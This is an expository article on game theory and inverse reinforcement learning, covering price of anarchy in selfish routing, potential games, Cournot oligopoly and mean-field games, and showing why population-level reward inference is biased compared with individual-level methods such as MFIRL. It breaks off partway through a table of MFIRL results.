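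Competitive markets are efficient for a different reason. By the first welfare theorem, a market equilibrium is Pareto efficient if people always want a little more of something, everyone takes prices as given, and everything people care about has a market. Consider an economy where people only trade what they already own, and suppose another allocation made one person better off and nobody worse off. At the market prices, that person's new goods must cost more than their income, or they would have bought them already. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their income. The new allocation would then be worth more than everything in the economy, which is impossible.

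A buyer in such a market may push up the price for other buyers, but the sellers gain what those buyers lose, so the effects cancel. By contrast, a driver who slows traffic pays nobody for the delay. The theorem guarantees only Pareto efficiency, so a market equilibrium can leave one person with almost everything. The equilibrium maximises the sum of payoffs if each person's payoff is their money plus the money value of their goods.

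### How much do real commuters lose?

Worst-case bounds apply to the least favourable network and amount of traffic. Suppose road A takes time 1 and road B takes time vx, where v is the volume of traffic and x is again the share on road B.

| Volume v | Equilibrium cost | Optimal cost | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 7/8 | 1.14 |
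| 10 | 1 | 39/40 | 1.03 |

Selfish routing does the most harm in moderate traffic. In light traffic, everyone should take road B and does. In heavy traffic, most drivers are on road A in both the equilibrium and the social optimum.

Studies of real road networks have found the same pattern, with a price of anarchy near 1 in both light and heavy traffic. In *When is selfish routing bad?*, Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2020) examined whether theory could justify this pattern and found that it is not universal. In some networks with only three roads, the ratio stays away from 1 at every volume of traffic.

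Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, measured the loss in Singapore, where tens of thousands of students carried sensors that recorded their journeys. From the trips between home and school, they estimated a price of anarchy between 1.11 and 1.22. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020), which uses data from the same project, cites upper bounds from 2017 of 1.18 for public transport, 1.86 for cars and 1.34 for both together. The overall figures therefore understate the possible loss for cars, where congestion matters most. Students may also not be representative of Singapore's commuters.

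One explanation for the modest loss is that Singapore's roads are often only lightly congested, as Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues point out. Another is that real travellers rarely choose between routes as unequal as those in the worst-case networks above, where road A takes an hour and road B takes no time when empty. With delays of degree 4, *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* shows that the worst case falls from 2.15 to about 1.70 if drivers ignore any route more than twice as long as the shortest one, measured by travel time on empty roads. If the routes also share no roads, it falls to about 1.37.

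The Singapore commuters were not exactly in equilibrium. Monnot and colleagues measured regret, the time a traveller could have saved by taking the best available alternative. In an equilibrium it would be zero, but the median was 4 minutes 40 seconds and the mean was close to 6 minutes. The smoothness argument can account for this regret. If C and C\* are now averages per trip, delays are affine and the average regret is R, the first step of the routing proof becomes C ≤ Σₑ cₑ(fₑ)f\*ₑ + R. The average trip then takes at most (4/3)(C\* + R).

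## What does a population in equilibrium maximise, if anything?

In equilibrium, selfish drivers minimise a quantity that is easy to write down, but it is not their total travel time. Many other games have such a quantity, though it rarely coincides with social welfare, and some games have none.

### Potential functions

A potential function P assigns one number to each joint strategy. Whenever a single player changes strategy, P changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. Games that have such a function are called potential games, and Monderer and Shapley introduced them in 1996.

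Ted and Jack's game is one of them. The first prisoner to confess cuts his own sentence by one year, and the second cuts his by two, so P is 0 when both stay silent, 1 when one confesses and 3 when both confess.

| | Potential P | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 0 | −2 |
| Only one confesses | 1 | −5 |
| Both confess | 3 | −6 |

In Ted and Jack's prisoner's dilemma, the potential is highest where the total payoff is lowest. This can happen because social welfare includes a part of each player's payoff that the potential leaves out. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, writes each player's payoff as the potential plus a non-strategic term, which depends only on what the others do. Ted's term is −1 if Jack stays silent and −6 if Jack confesses, and it makes up a large part of his payoff.

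Multiplying Ted's payoffs by ten, as in the earlier example, changes the social optimum, but P still describes both prisoners' incentives. Ted's gains are now ten times the change in P, and P still rises whenever either prisoner gains. Game theorists call such a function a weighted potential.

In a finite game, any joint strategy that maximises the potential P is an equilibrium, because no player can raise P alone. Players who take turns improving their own payoffs also reach an equilibrium, since P rises at every step and the number of joint strategies is finite. But P may be higher at another equilibrium. In the stag hunt, P is 0 if both hunt stag, −1 if only one does and 2 if both hunt hare. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and P is higher at the hare equilibrium, which both hunters like less. If P is smooth and concave and the players choose from convex sets, such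 as intervals, every equilibrium maximises P.

### What selfish drivers minimise

Traffic had a potential function forty years before Monderer and Shapley's paper. In 1956 Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten showed that traffic is in equilibrium when it minimises

Σₑ ∫₀^(fₑ) cₑ(u) du,

where fₑ is the traffic on road e and cₑ is its travel time, which rises with traffic. The total travel time is Σₑ fₑcₑ(fₑ), which is a different function. In the two-road network, Beckmann's function is (1 − x) + x², because the integral of 2u from 0 to x is x².

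| Share x on road B | Beckmann's function | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 13/16 | 7/8 |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 13/16 | 11/8 |

As x rises from 1/4 to 1/2, Beckmann's function falls and the average trip gets longer.

TU Berlin's *Beckmann's mathematical programming formulation* gives the function but remarks that its author knows of no intuitive motivation for it. Counting whole cars provides one. Suppose a road takes one hour per car using it, and three cars join one after another. If each driver writes down the travel time on joining, the entries are 1, 2 and 3 hours, which add up to 6. The actual total is 9, because all three cars now take three hours each. If any one of them leaves, that driver saves three hours, and the sum of the entries also falls by three, from 6 to 3. The sum is therefore a potential function. It leaves out the delay that later cars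 cause to earlier ones, here three hours. Beckmann's integral is the same sum for a continuous stream of traffic.

*A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney, 2004) calls the result an enormous advance because it turned a problem with many independent decision-makers into a single optimisation. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten thought computers were still too primitive, so their 1956 book offered no algorithm, and more than a decade passed before researchers took much notice. The book compares traffic with mechanics, where equilibria also solve optimisation problems, a fact that had prompted "some speculation about nature's grand design". The optimisation in traffic reflects no such design, since no driver is trying to minimise the integral and a planner would have no reason to.

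### Delays that make the equilibrium optimal

A network's equilibrium can be the social optimum of another network with the same roads but different delays. Roughgarden and Tardos point out that, by the planner's rule for comparing roads, traffic that is optimal under the delays c(x) is in equilibrium under the delays c(x) + x·c′(x), the derivative of x·c(x).

To go the other way, start with the actual delay l(x) and look for a delay m(x) that satisfies

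d/dx [x·m(x)] = l(x).

Integrating from 0 to x and dividing by x gives

m(x) = (1/x) ∫₀ˣ l(u) du.

m(x) is the average of the actual delay l over traffic levels from zero to x. If every road had delay m instead of l, the total travel time would equal Beckmann's function, and the routes that selfish drivers choose under l would minimise it.

In the two-road network, the delay on road A stays at 1, and the delay on road B changes from 2x to x. If the delays were 1 and x, a planner would send half the drivers down each road, which is how selfish drivers split when the delays are 1 and 2x. An observer who took the equilibrium for a social optimum would therefore think that the delay on road B grows with traffic half as fast as it does. More generally, ax + b becomes ax/2 + b, and x⁴ becomes x⁴/5.

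The rule also bounds the price of anarchy. With affine delays, m is at least half of l, so the total travel time is never more than twice Beckmann's function. The equilibrium minimises that function, and the function's value at the optimum is no more than the optimal total travel time. Selfish routing therefore at most doubles the optimal total. Roughgarden and Tardos call bounds of this kind good but not optimal, and the true worst case for affine delays is 4/3. For polynomials of degree 4, the same argument gives a bound of 5, but the true worst case is about 2.15.

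### What competing firms maximise

In traffic, drivers bear the consequences of each other's choices, whereas firms competing in a market affect their customers as well as each other. *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?* (Slade, 1994) starts from two familiar cases: a monopolist maximises profit, and a competitive industry behaves as if it were maximising social welfare. An oligopoly, a market with only a few firms, lies in between. The paper derives the conditions under which an oligopoly's equilibria are those of a single "fictitious" objective.

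The standard model is Cournot's, from 1838. Each of n firms chooses how much of the same product to make. Firm i makes qᵢ, the total is Q, the price is a − bQ and each unit costs c to make. Firm i's profit is qᵢ(a − c − bQ), so one more unit adds

a − c − bQ − bqᵢ

to its profit. The last term is what the firm loses because the price falls on everything it already sells. The function with exactly these derivatives is

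P = (a − c)Q − (b/2)(Q² + Σqᵢ²).

Two natural measures of welfare can be compared with it. Joint profit counts only the firms and equals (a − c)Q − bQ². Total surplus, the value of the goods to buyers minus the cost of making them, equals (a − c)Q − (b/2)Q². *Efficiency Loss in a Cournot Oligopoly with Convex Market Demand* (2012) uses total surplus, which covers both consumers and suppliers.

If the firms produce equal amounts, as they do in equilibrium, Σqᵢ² is Q²/n and the potential becomes

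(a − c)Q − (b/2)(1 + 1/n)Q².

With one firm, the quantity that the equilibrium maximises is joint profit. As the number of firms n grows, this quantity moves away from joint profit and approaches total surplus. Suppose, for example, that the price is 20 − Q and each unit costs 8.

| Firms | Output Q | Joint profit | Consumers' surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
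| 2 | 8 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 60.5 | 71.5 |
| Limit of many firms | 12 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

With two firms, the price of anarchy is 9/8 whether or not welfare includes their customers. With eleven, it is about 3.3 if welfare includes only the firms, and less than 1.01 if it includes their customers too.

The externality is negative if we count only the other firms, and positive if we also count buyers. When a firm makes one more unit, the price falls by b. The other firms lose b on each unit they sell, or b(Q − qᵢ) altogether, so from the firms' point of view everyone produces too much. But buyers gain b on every unit sold, or bQ altogether. The net effect on everyone else is a gain of bqᵢ, so from society's point of view each firm produces too little. When there are many firms, each one's output is small, so this net gain almost disappears, but the loss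 to the other firms does not.

Yildiz notes that Cournot's model has an exact potential only if demand is linear. Something weaker survives for other demand curves. Bergstrom and Varian (1985), in *Two Remarks on Cournot Equilibria*, also took up the question of what the equilibrium maximises. If p(Q) is the price and all firms have the same unit cost, setting each firm's marginal profit to zero and averaging over the firms gives

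p(Q) − c + Q·p′(Q)/n = 0.

The left-hand side is the derivative of a weighted average, with weight 1/n on joint profit and 1 − 1/n on total surplus. If this derivative falls as Q rises, total output in equilibrium maximises that average. The average depends only on total output, and it is not a potential function because its changes need not match what a firm gains by deviating.

Economists use such functions to save computing time. *Solving oligopolistic equilibrium problems with convex optimization* (2020) shows that most models of imperfect competition in energy economics reduce to maximising total surplus plus terms for market power. One large model ran 640 times faster when solved this way. In the linear example above, the market-power term is −(b/2)Σqᵢ².

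### Crowds and single agents

In a mean-field game, no single agent can change the population's distribution μ, so a potential is defined using derivatives. The game has a potential F(μ) if the reward in each state equals the derivative of F with respect to the share of agents in that state. In such a game, when a small share of the population moves from one state to another, F changes by that share times each mover's gain in reward.

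Suppose a town has a near beach and a far beach, and a share x of the residents go to the near one. Their reward is 1/2 − x, because the beach is convenient but they dislike crowds. The reward at the far beach is −(1 − x). In equilibrium the two are equal, which happens at x = 3/4, and everyone gets −1/4. The potential is

F(x) = x/2 − x²/2 − (1 − x)²/2,

which is highest at 3/4. The average reward is x/2 − x² − (1 − x)², which is highest at 5/8. (In the efficient crowds that Cardaliaguet and Rainer describe, by contrast, the average cost is itself the potential.)

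Now suppose the town has only one resident, who never meets a crowd but gets bored of going to the same place. This person spends a share x of their days at the near beach, and their utility over the summer is F(x), so they also choose x = 3/4. The share of visits to each beach is the same in both towns, but for the lone resident F is welfare and 3/4 is the best choice, while the residents of the first town would be better off at 5/8.

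The equivalence holds far beyond beaches. Let d(s, a) be the share of time, discounted as usual, that an agent spends in state s taking action a. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises Σ d(s, a) r(s, a), which is linear in d. Concave-utility reinforcement learning replaces this sum with a concave function F(d), which can represent a taste for variety, an aversion to risk or a reluctance to depart from habit. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, build on a theorem of Geist and colleagues: a policy solves such a problem exactly when it is an equilibrium of the mean-field game with reward

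R(s, a, d) = ∂F/∂d(s, a).

The proof is short. The possible d form a convex set, so a concave F is at its maximum at d\* exactly when no small step from d\* towards another possible d would raise it. To first order, such a step changes F in proportion to

Σ (d(s, a) − d\*(s, a)) R(s, a, d\*).

This sum is also what a lone agent would gain by switching from d\* to d while the rest of the population stayed at d\*. If it is not positive for any d, d\* is both the maximum and an equilibrium. The argument requires that the population affects rewards but not transitions.

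No fixed rewards for the beaches would make the 3/4 split the only best choice. If one beach had a higher reward, the agent would always go there, and if the rewards were equal, every split would be equally good. Çelikok and colleagues give an example where assuming fixed rewards misleads inverse learning. A ship's captain can sail to three ports worth 10, 5 and 1, past sharks that carry a penalty of 100. The direct course to the best port leaves no room for error, and the captain finds precise steering tiring, so they take a more forgiving course to the second-best port. A standard learner assumes that the captain maximises a fixed reward with no penalty for effort. On that assumption, the captain's choice would be a mistake under the true rewards, so the learner rules those rewards out however much data it has. Çelikok and colleagues instead look for rewards, possibly dependent on d, that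 make the observed behaviour an equilibrium of the corresponding game.

### Games without a potential

An exact potential requires symmetry between players. When strategies are numbers and payoffs are smooth, Yildiz gives the condition as

∂²uᵢ/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ = ∂²uⱼ/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ

for every pair of players. A change in Ben's choice must affect Ann's marginal payoff exactly as much as a change in hers affects his. Traffic models need a similar condition once the traffic on one road can slow another. As Boyce and colleagues explain, if the two roads do not affect each other in the same way, the equilibrium conditions no longer come from an optimisation problem. Researchers have had other methods for computing such equilibria since about 1980.

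We can test whether a finite game has a potential by adding up the change in payoff to whichever player switches at each step around a loop. The changes must sum to zero, because the potential has to return to its starting value. In matching pennies, suppose both coins start as heads and the second player wins if they differ. The second player gains 2 by switching to tails, then the first gains 2 by switching to tails, the second gains 2 by going back to heads, and the first gains 2 by doing the same. The coins are back where they started, but the gains sum to 8, so the game has no potential. For Ted and Jack, the changes around the loop are +1, +2, −2 and −1, which sum to zero.

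In a game with two players, two strategies each and payoffs drawn at random, the changes would almost never add up to exactly zero. An ordinal potential is easier to find, because it only has to move in the same direction as the deviating player's payoff. For Cournot firms that have equal, constant unit costs and all produce something, the product of their outputs multiplied by the profit per unit is an ordinal potential, even when demand is not linear. The random two-by-two game lacks an ordinal potential only if the improvements run in a circle, which happens in two of the sixteen equally likely patterns, or one game in eight.

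Matching pennies is one of those games, and rock-paper-scissors has the same problem in a large population. Suppose agents meet at random, and the winner of each meeting gets 1 from the loser. More rock players make paper more rewarding, but more paper players make rock less rewarding, so the symmetry fails. If most agents play rock, agents gain by switching to paper. Once paper is common, they gain by switching to scissors, and later to rock again. In the only equilibrium, a third of the population plays each move. Maximising social welfare doesn't single out this equilibrium either, because the average reward is zero whatever mix the population plays.

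## What goes wrong when a learner treats the population as one agent?

A population in equilibrium may behave as if it were maximising something, but that quantity is rarely its welfare. *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2017; ICLR 2018) introduced the first inverse-learning method for very large populations. The method nevertheless treats the population as a single agent maximising its average reward. It uses a theorem whose proof contains an error, and a learner that relies on the theorem can infer the wrong rewards even from perfect data.

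### From many agents to one

In the model, each person is in one of several states, such as the topic they are posting about on social media. At each step, people on topic i choose the probability π(j | i) of moving to each topic j. Their reward can depend on the distribution μ of people over topics and on their own choice, but not on what people on other topics are choosing at that moment. Yang and colleagues call this the locality assumption. A solution of the game is an equilibrium in which the people on a topic cannot do better by changing their choice while everyone else's stays the same.

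They then describe the whole population as one agent in a Markov decision process.

| Decision process | Meaning for the population |
|---|---|
| State | the distribution μ |
| Action | the policy π, which covers every topic |
| Reward | the average reward R(μ, π) |
| Transition | the next distribution, which μ and π determine exactly |

Their theorem is that an equilibrium of the game solves this decision process. If it did, any single-agent inverse-learning method would also work for a population, with the observed distributions and policies in place of the expert's states and actions. This is population-level inference. One attraction is that the decision process does not become harder to solve as the population grows, because its size depends only on the number of topics.

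Yang and colleagues infer the reward with a maximum-entropy method, which assumes that the probability of a whole day's behaviour is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. They represent the reward with a neural network. Training alternates between adjusting the network so that real days score higher than simulated ones and improving the policy that generates the simulated days.

### A test on Twitter

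Yang and colleagues tried the method on 406 Twitter users in Atlanta. They listed the 14 topics trending in the city at nine each morning for 27 days, and every hour until midnight they counted how many users were posting on each topic and how many had switched. A fifteenth category covered users who posted on none of these topics. They trained the model on the first 21 days and used it to forecast the remaining six from each morning's initial distribution of users across topics.

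The forecasts' error was 58 per cent lower for the final hour, and 40 per cent lower over the whole day, than that of vector autoregression, a standard statistical method for forecasting several quantities together. A recurrent neural network did far worse than either. The learned reward was highest when people crowded into topics that were already popular.

But the test measured prediction, and nobody knew the users' true rewards. The reward also affected the forecasts only through a single number, k, which sets how strongly users flock to topics more popular than their own. Training gave k = 8.64, at which a user on a topic with 10 per cent of the population is, on average, about 2.7 times as likely to switch to a topic with 30 per cent as to stay. Any other reward that led to a similar k would have forecast the six days about equally well. Yang and colleagues wrote that the link between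 the learned rewards and anything the users were optimising needed more study.

### Where the proof fails

Let Vₜ(i) be the most that a person on topic i at time t can expect to earn from then on, in equilibrium. If rewards depend only on topics and the distribution, then

Vₜ(i) = max Σⱼ π(j | i) [r(i, j, μₜ) + Vₜ₊₁(j)],

where the maximum is over that person's own choice. The values Vₜ₊₁(j) depend on how crowded each topic will be in the next period. One person cannot change that, so it is right to hold these values fixed here.

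The proof next averages over the population:

Σᵢ μₜ(i) Vₜ(i) = max { R(μₜ, π) + Σⱼ μₜ₊₁(j) Vₜ₊₁(j) }.

The maximum is now over the policy for all topics, and μₜ₊₁ is the distribution that this policy produces. This step is also correct because people on different topics choose separately, so maximising each part maximises the sum.

The last step replaces the sum Σⱼ μₜ₊₁(j) Vₜ₊₁(j) with W(μₜ₊₁), the value to the whole population of starting the next period with the distribution μₜ₊₁. The two are equal under the equilibrium policy, but taking a maximum means comparing that policy with all the others. Another policy would make the topics more or less crowded, which would change the values Vₜ₊₁(j). W includes this change, but the sum doesn't, because it holds the values at their equilibrium levels.

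A planner has to let them change. Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, give the planner's equation in a general form. For rewards, and without shocks that hit everyone at once, it is

W(μ) = max { R(μ, π) + γW(μ′) },

where μ′ is the distribution that π produces from μ. The value of the next period is a function of the new distribution, so the planner takes into account that moving people to a topic makes it more crowded for everyone there. When rewards depend only on topics and the distribution, people can affect one another only by changing the next distribution. Holding the next period's values fixed therefore removes the whole externality.

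The two-road network fits the model and contradicts the theorem. Every driver begins in a third state, the start, and moves to road A or road B. In the next period, the reward is −1 on road A and −2x on road B. The reward at the start is −3 per period, so nobody stays there. Everyone receives this reward once, so it can be ignored. Rewards depend only on a driver's state and the distribution of drivers, so the locality assumption holds.

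| Share x on road B | Average cost with road costs held at equilibrium levels | Actual average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 | 7/8 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 1 | 11/8 |

In equilibrium, half the drivers take road B (x = 1/2) and both roads cost 1. If the costs are held at those levels, every split has the same average cost, so the equilibrium counts as a maximum. But the decision process uses the actual average cost, which is lowest at x = 1/4. Its optimal policy therefore sends a quarter of the drivers down road B, rather than the half that the theorem implies.

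Yang and colleagues explain in their appendix why this reduction fails when a person's reward depends on what everybody else is choosing at that moment. The locality assumption excludes such games, but not congestion, which operates through the distribution one period later.

### The bias in the inferred reward

Suppose a learner knows that road A costs 1 and that road B costs θx, but doesn't know θ. It observes half of the drivers on each road. If it correctly assumes an equilibrium, the two roads must cost the same, so θ/2 = 1 and θ = 2. A population-level learner assumes instead that the split minimises the average cost,

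(1 − x) + θx².

The derivative is zero when 2θx = 1, so x = 1/2 gives θ = 1. The inferred delay is half the true one. Observing the same network for longer would only make the learner more confident in this incorrect estimate.

The error grows with the steepness of the delay. If road B costs θxᵈ and both roads are in use, selfish drivers fill road B until θxᵈ = 1. A planner would stop at (d + 1)θxᵈ = 1. A learner that mistakes the drivers for a planner therefore infers

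θ/(d + 1),

which is the same translation between delays that turns an equilibrium into the optimum of another network.

The inferred delay is too small because a planner keeps drivers off road B partly to avoid delaying the other drivers there. If we attribute this motive to selfish drivers, a smaller delay is enough to explain why road B isn't busier. Similarly, in the town with two beaches, a population-level learner that knew how convenient the near beach was would infer that residents dislike crowds half as much as they do.

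With θ = 1, the observed traffic looks optimal. The average delay appears to be 3/4, the lowest possible for that value of θ. The true average is 1 and could be reduced to 7/8. A toll therefore seems unnecessary, although a toll of 1/2 on road B would reduce its share of traffic to the optimal 1/4. Population-level inference looks for rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal for the group, so it is poorly suited to finding out whether the group could do better.

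On a real road, anyone could discover the mistake by timing journeys. It is harder to catch when the reward depends on something only the people involved experience, such as the annoyance of being in a crowd.

### Why good predictions do not reveal the error

The wrong delay predicts the observed traffic perfectly, because whatever share x between 0 and 1 the learner sees on road B, setting θ = 1/(2x) makes that share optimal. One observation therefore cannot contradict the assumption that drivers cooperate. Traffic observed after a change in the network may contradict it, but some changes leave the error hidden. The table shows what happens if the learner keeps θ = 1, continues to assume cooperation, and knows the new cost of road A.

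| Cost of road A | Actual share on road B | Predicted share on road B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2(1 − x) | 1/2 | 2/3 |

In the second row, road A has become faster. The learner has the wrong delay for road B and the wrong objective for the drivers, but the two errors cancel. They would cancel for any constant delay on road A that left both roads in use.

In the third row, roadworks have made road A as prone to congestion as road B. The drivers split evenly, which is now also the social optimum. But the learner has the full delay for road A and only half the delay for road B, so its mistakes no longer cancel, and it predicts that two-thirds of the drivers will take road B. If an authority used the inferred delay to direct traffic, it would move drivers to the predicted split and raise the average delay from 1 to 10/9.

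The inferred delay can also give wrong predictions on the original network if someone uses it in a model of selfish drivers. If the delay on road B were only x, road B would never be slower than road A, so the model would predict that everyone takes it. With everyone on road B, the actual delay would be 2.

The Twitter test could not have detected such an error, because a wrong reward can pass a test in which only the day's topics change. The six test days involved the same users on the same platform.

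### How later work found the problem

Four years after the ICLR paper, Chen and colleagues pointed out that the reduction holds only for fully cooperative populations. They reasoned that the decision process's reward is the population's average reward and its transitions make the distribution follow from the policy, so solving it gives a social optimum. If the observed behaviour comes from an equilibrium that is not a social optimum, the result is what they call biased reward inference.

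They write population-level inference as a search for the reward that maximises

J(observed behaviour) − max J(any common behaviour),

where J is the average total reward under the candidate reward. The score is zero if the observed behaviour is optimal and negative otherwise. In the two-road network, the true delay, with θ = 2, scores −1 − (−7/8) = −1/8, while θ = 1 scores zero. So the learner prefers the wrong delay to the right one. In general, the true reward's score is minus the welfare lost at the equilibrium, and the learner penalises the truth more heavily the less efficient the equilibrium is. When nothing is lost, the truth is not penalised. If road A cost its own share of the traffic, for example, the equilibrium would be optimal and the learner would correctly infer θ = 2.

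Simulations by Chen and colleagues are consistent with this diagnosis. They changed how agents move between states, then compared population-level inference with a method based on individual incentives. Population-level inference had larger average errors in the policy in all three of their non-cooperative models, though the difference was slight in one.

Ramponi and colleagues reviewed both papers and agreed that Yang and colleagues had implicitly assumed that the population they observed was solving a planner's problem. Later papers describe the reduction as if it had always been about cooperation, although the original theorem was about Nash equilibria and did not mention cooperation. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) places the reduction in a fully cooperative setting with a shared societal reward, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement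 Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) says that it applies to a cooperative game. The reduction is valid in that cooperative setting.

Chen and colleagues still treat the social optimum as a kind of equilibrium, and a unique equilibrium as optimal. The two-road network and the population version of the prisoner's dilemma are counterexamples to both claims.

A social optimum need not be an equilibrium, though the two are easy to confuse because an optimum is compared with more alternatives. *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games beyond Perfect Homogeneity* (2025) defines a social optimum as a set of choices that is best for the whole population compared with any other set, not only with those in which one player deviates. That comparison uses the population's total payoff, whereas an equilibrium requires only that no player can raise their own payoff by deviating.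 A driver who leaves road A at the optimum raises their own payoff but not the total, so the optimum is not an equilibrium.

Population-level inference can fail even in a game with only one equilibrium, because that equilibrium need not be optimal. In the two-road network, which has only one equilibrium, the inferred delay is wrong by a factor of two.

### When the agents really are a team

The assumption of a shared objective can be correct, most obviously when one designer has built all the agents to do a job together. Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study teams of robots on cooperative tasks. In one, the robots have to gather without an agreed meeting place. In another, they chase a prey that moves one and a half times as fast as they do. The theory looks for a single reward, a function of the state and of all the robots'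 actions, under which the team's joint policy is optimal. The feasible rewards then have the same form as for one agent:

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − (a penalty for joint actions the team never takes).

Here a is the list of all the robots' actions, the sum is over the next states s′, and V can be any function of the state. For these two tasks, Tian and colleagues produced the expert behaviour by training simulated robots on the task's own reward, so it is reasonable to treat each team as one agent. The prey has the opposite aim, but it follows a fixed strategy, so it can count as part of the environment. If the prey were also learning, no single reward could describe both the robots and the prey.

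Tian and colleagues' main contribution is a way to learn from fewer demonstrations by adding rotated and reflected copies of each one. On physical robots, this reduced the total distance travelled by 13 per cent in the gathering task and by 17 per cent in the chase. These figures measure how well the robots performed the tasks, and the inferred reward could still differ from the one used in training.

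Even when all the agents share a reward, a population-level learner can go wrong, because the team can be stuck in a bad equilibrium. In the fruit-naming game both players receive the same payoff, and tossing coins is an equilibrium that earns them half of what they could get. Suppose the learner watches them do this and has to infer how much a match is worth, given that a mismatch is worth zero. Tossing coins is the best they can do only if a match is also worth nothing, so the learner concludes that the players do not care whether the names match. The observer needs some reason to think that the team has found its optimum, such as knowing how it was trained.

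Even when a large population does maximise its welfare, its behaviour may not reveal what each member wants. Cao, Li and Wang (2026), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise*, infer costs from populations that minimise their total cost, and show that many different costs explain the same behaviour. One reason is visible in their formula for the social cost. Suppose that each agent has a position X and pays q(X − sx̄)², where x̄ is the average position, so that it wants to be at s times the average. The average cost is then

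q · (average of X²) − q(2s − s²)x̄².

The factor 2s − s² is 3/4 both when s is 1/2 and when s is 3/2. A planner would therefore give the same instructions to a population whose agents want to be at half the average position as to one whose agents want to be at one and a half times it. Without the planner, an agent at the average position would want to move inwards in the first population and outwards in the second.

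## How can rewards be learned from individual incentives instead?

A learner that assumes agents are selfish can study them one at a time, which is called individual-level inference. The data show how the other agents behaved, so the learner can hold that behaviour fixed and look for a reward under which each agent's behaviour is a best response to it.

For a large population, the learner chooses the reward that maximises

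J(μ, π) − max J(μ, π′),

where μ is the observed sequence of distributions, π is the observed policy, and the maximum is over every policy π′ that a single agent could have used instead. The score is zero if the observed behaviour is an equilibrium under the candidate reward, and negative otherwise. Population-level inference uses a similar score, but there the distribution changes along with the policy, as it would for a planner.

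In the two-road network, the learner sees half of the drivers on each road and has to find θ in road B's cost, θx. At that split, road B costs θ/2 and road A costs 1. If the costs differed, some drivers would gain by switching, so θ/2 must equal 1, and the learner correctly infers that θ = 2.

| θ | Population-level score | Individual-level score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1/4 |
| 2 | −1/8 | 0 |
| 3 | −1/3 | −1/4 |

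At θ = 1, for example, the drivers would have an average cost of 3/4, but a driver who always took road B would have a cost of only 1/2, so the individual-level score is 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4. With θ = 2 and selfish drivers, the learner also predicts the even split after the roadworks on road A, which the population-level learner got wrong.

The same idea works for a few players. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) turns one problem with N players into N problems with one agent each. For instance, once Ben's choice of music is fixed, it is part of Ann's surroundings, and the learner can use any single-agent method to infer her reward. This saves a lot of computation, because the learner never has to compute the equilibrium a candidate reward would lead to.

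Inferring rewards from individual incentives still depends on a model of how agents behave. If the drivers were following a planner's instructions, with a quarter of them on road B, the learner would set θ/4 = 1 and infer θ = 4, twice the true value.

### MFIRL

Chen and colleagues found the fault in population-level inference and, in the same paper, proposed an individual-level method called mean field inverse reinforcement learning (MFIRL). It uses recordings that each list one agent's states and actions over time.

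MFIRL first estimates the population's distribution at each time as the share of recorded agents in each state, then keeps this estimate fixed.

It then takes a candidate reward, in the form of a neural network with adjustable parameters, and computes a response to the estimated distribution by working backwards from the last period. Let Q(t, s, a) be the most an agent can expect to earn from time t onwards if it takes action a in state s. Then

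Q(t, s, a) = r(s, a, μₜ) + γ E[ max Q(t + 1, s′, a′) ],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. A best response always takes the action with the highest Q. This is awkward for training, because a small change in the reward usually leaves the best action as it was and occasionally switches it abruptly. MFIRL therefore uses a soft best response, which takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). The larger β is, the closer this comes to a true best response.

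Finally, MFIRL compares the total reward in the recordings with what the soft best response would earn and adjusts the parameters to raise the first relative to the second. It repeats the last two steps many times. It needs a simulator of the environment but not a formula for the transitions.

The soft response introduces an error of its own. In the two-road network the error is zero, because the drivers split evenly. If the delay on road B is instead 4x, a quarter of the drivers take it in equilibrium. With β = 1, however, the soft version of the score is highest at a delay of about 6.1x. At that delay, 37 per cent of the soft responders would still take road B. The real drivers, with only 25 per cent on road B, appear to do better than the soft responders, so 6.1x scores higher than the true delay. With β = 10 the inferred delay is about 4.2x. The error is small when the differences in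 total reward between actions are large compared with 1/β. Chen and colleagues used β = 1 in their tests.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, in the version with exact best responses, the true parameters give a score of zero when data is unlimited. Other parameters can also give zero, including any that make the reward constant. The researchers say they do not try to find all the solutions, since any of them explains the demonstrations.

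### How well does MFIRL work?

Chen and colleagues tested MFIRL on five simulated models with 100 agents and 50 time steps. In the investment model, each agent is a firm that decides whether to pay to improve its product, which improves more slowly when the market's average quality is high. The other four model the spread of malware, the spread of a virus, rock-paper-scissors and a choice between left and right. The demonstrations came from equilibria in the investment, malware and rock-paper-scissors models, and from social optima in the other two.

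After a reward was learned, the way agents move between states was changed, and the socially optimal policy was computed under both the learned reward and the true one. The policy error measures how far apart the two policies are. This checks whether a planner who relied on the learned reward would give the right instructions.

| Model | Policy error, MFIRL | Policy error, population-level | True optimal return | Return, MFIRL | Return, population-level |
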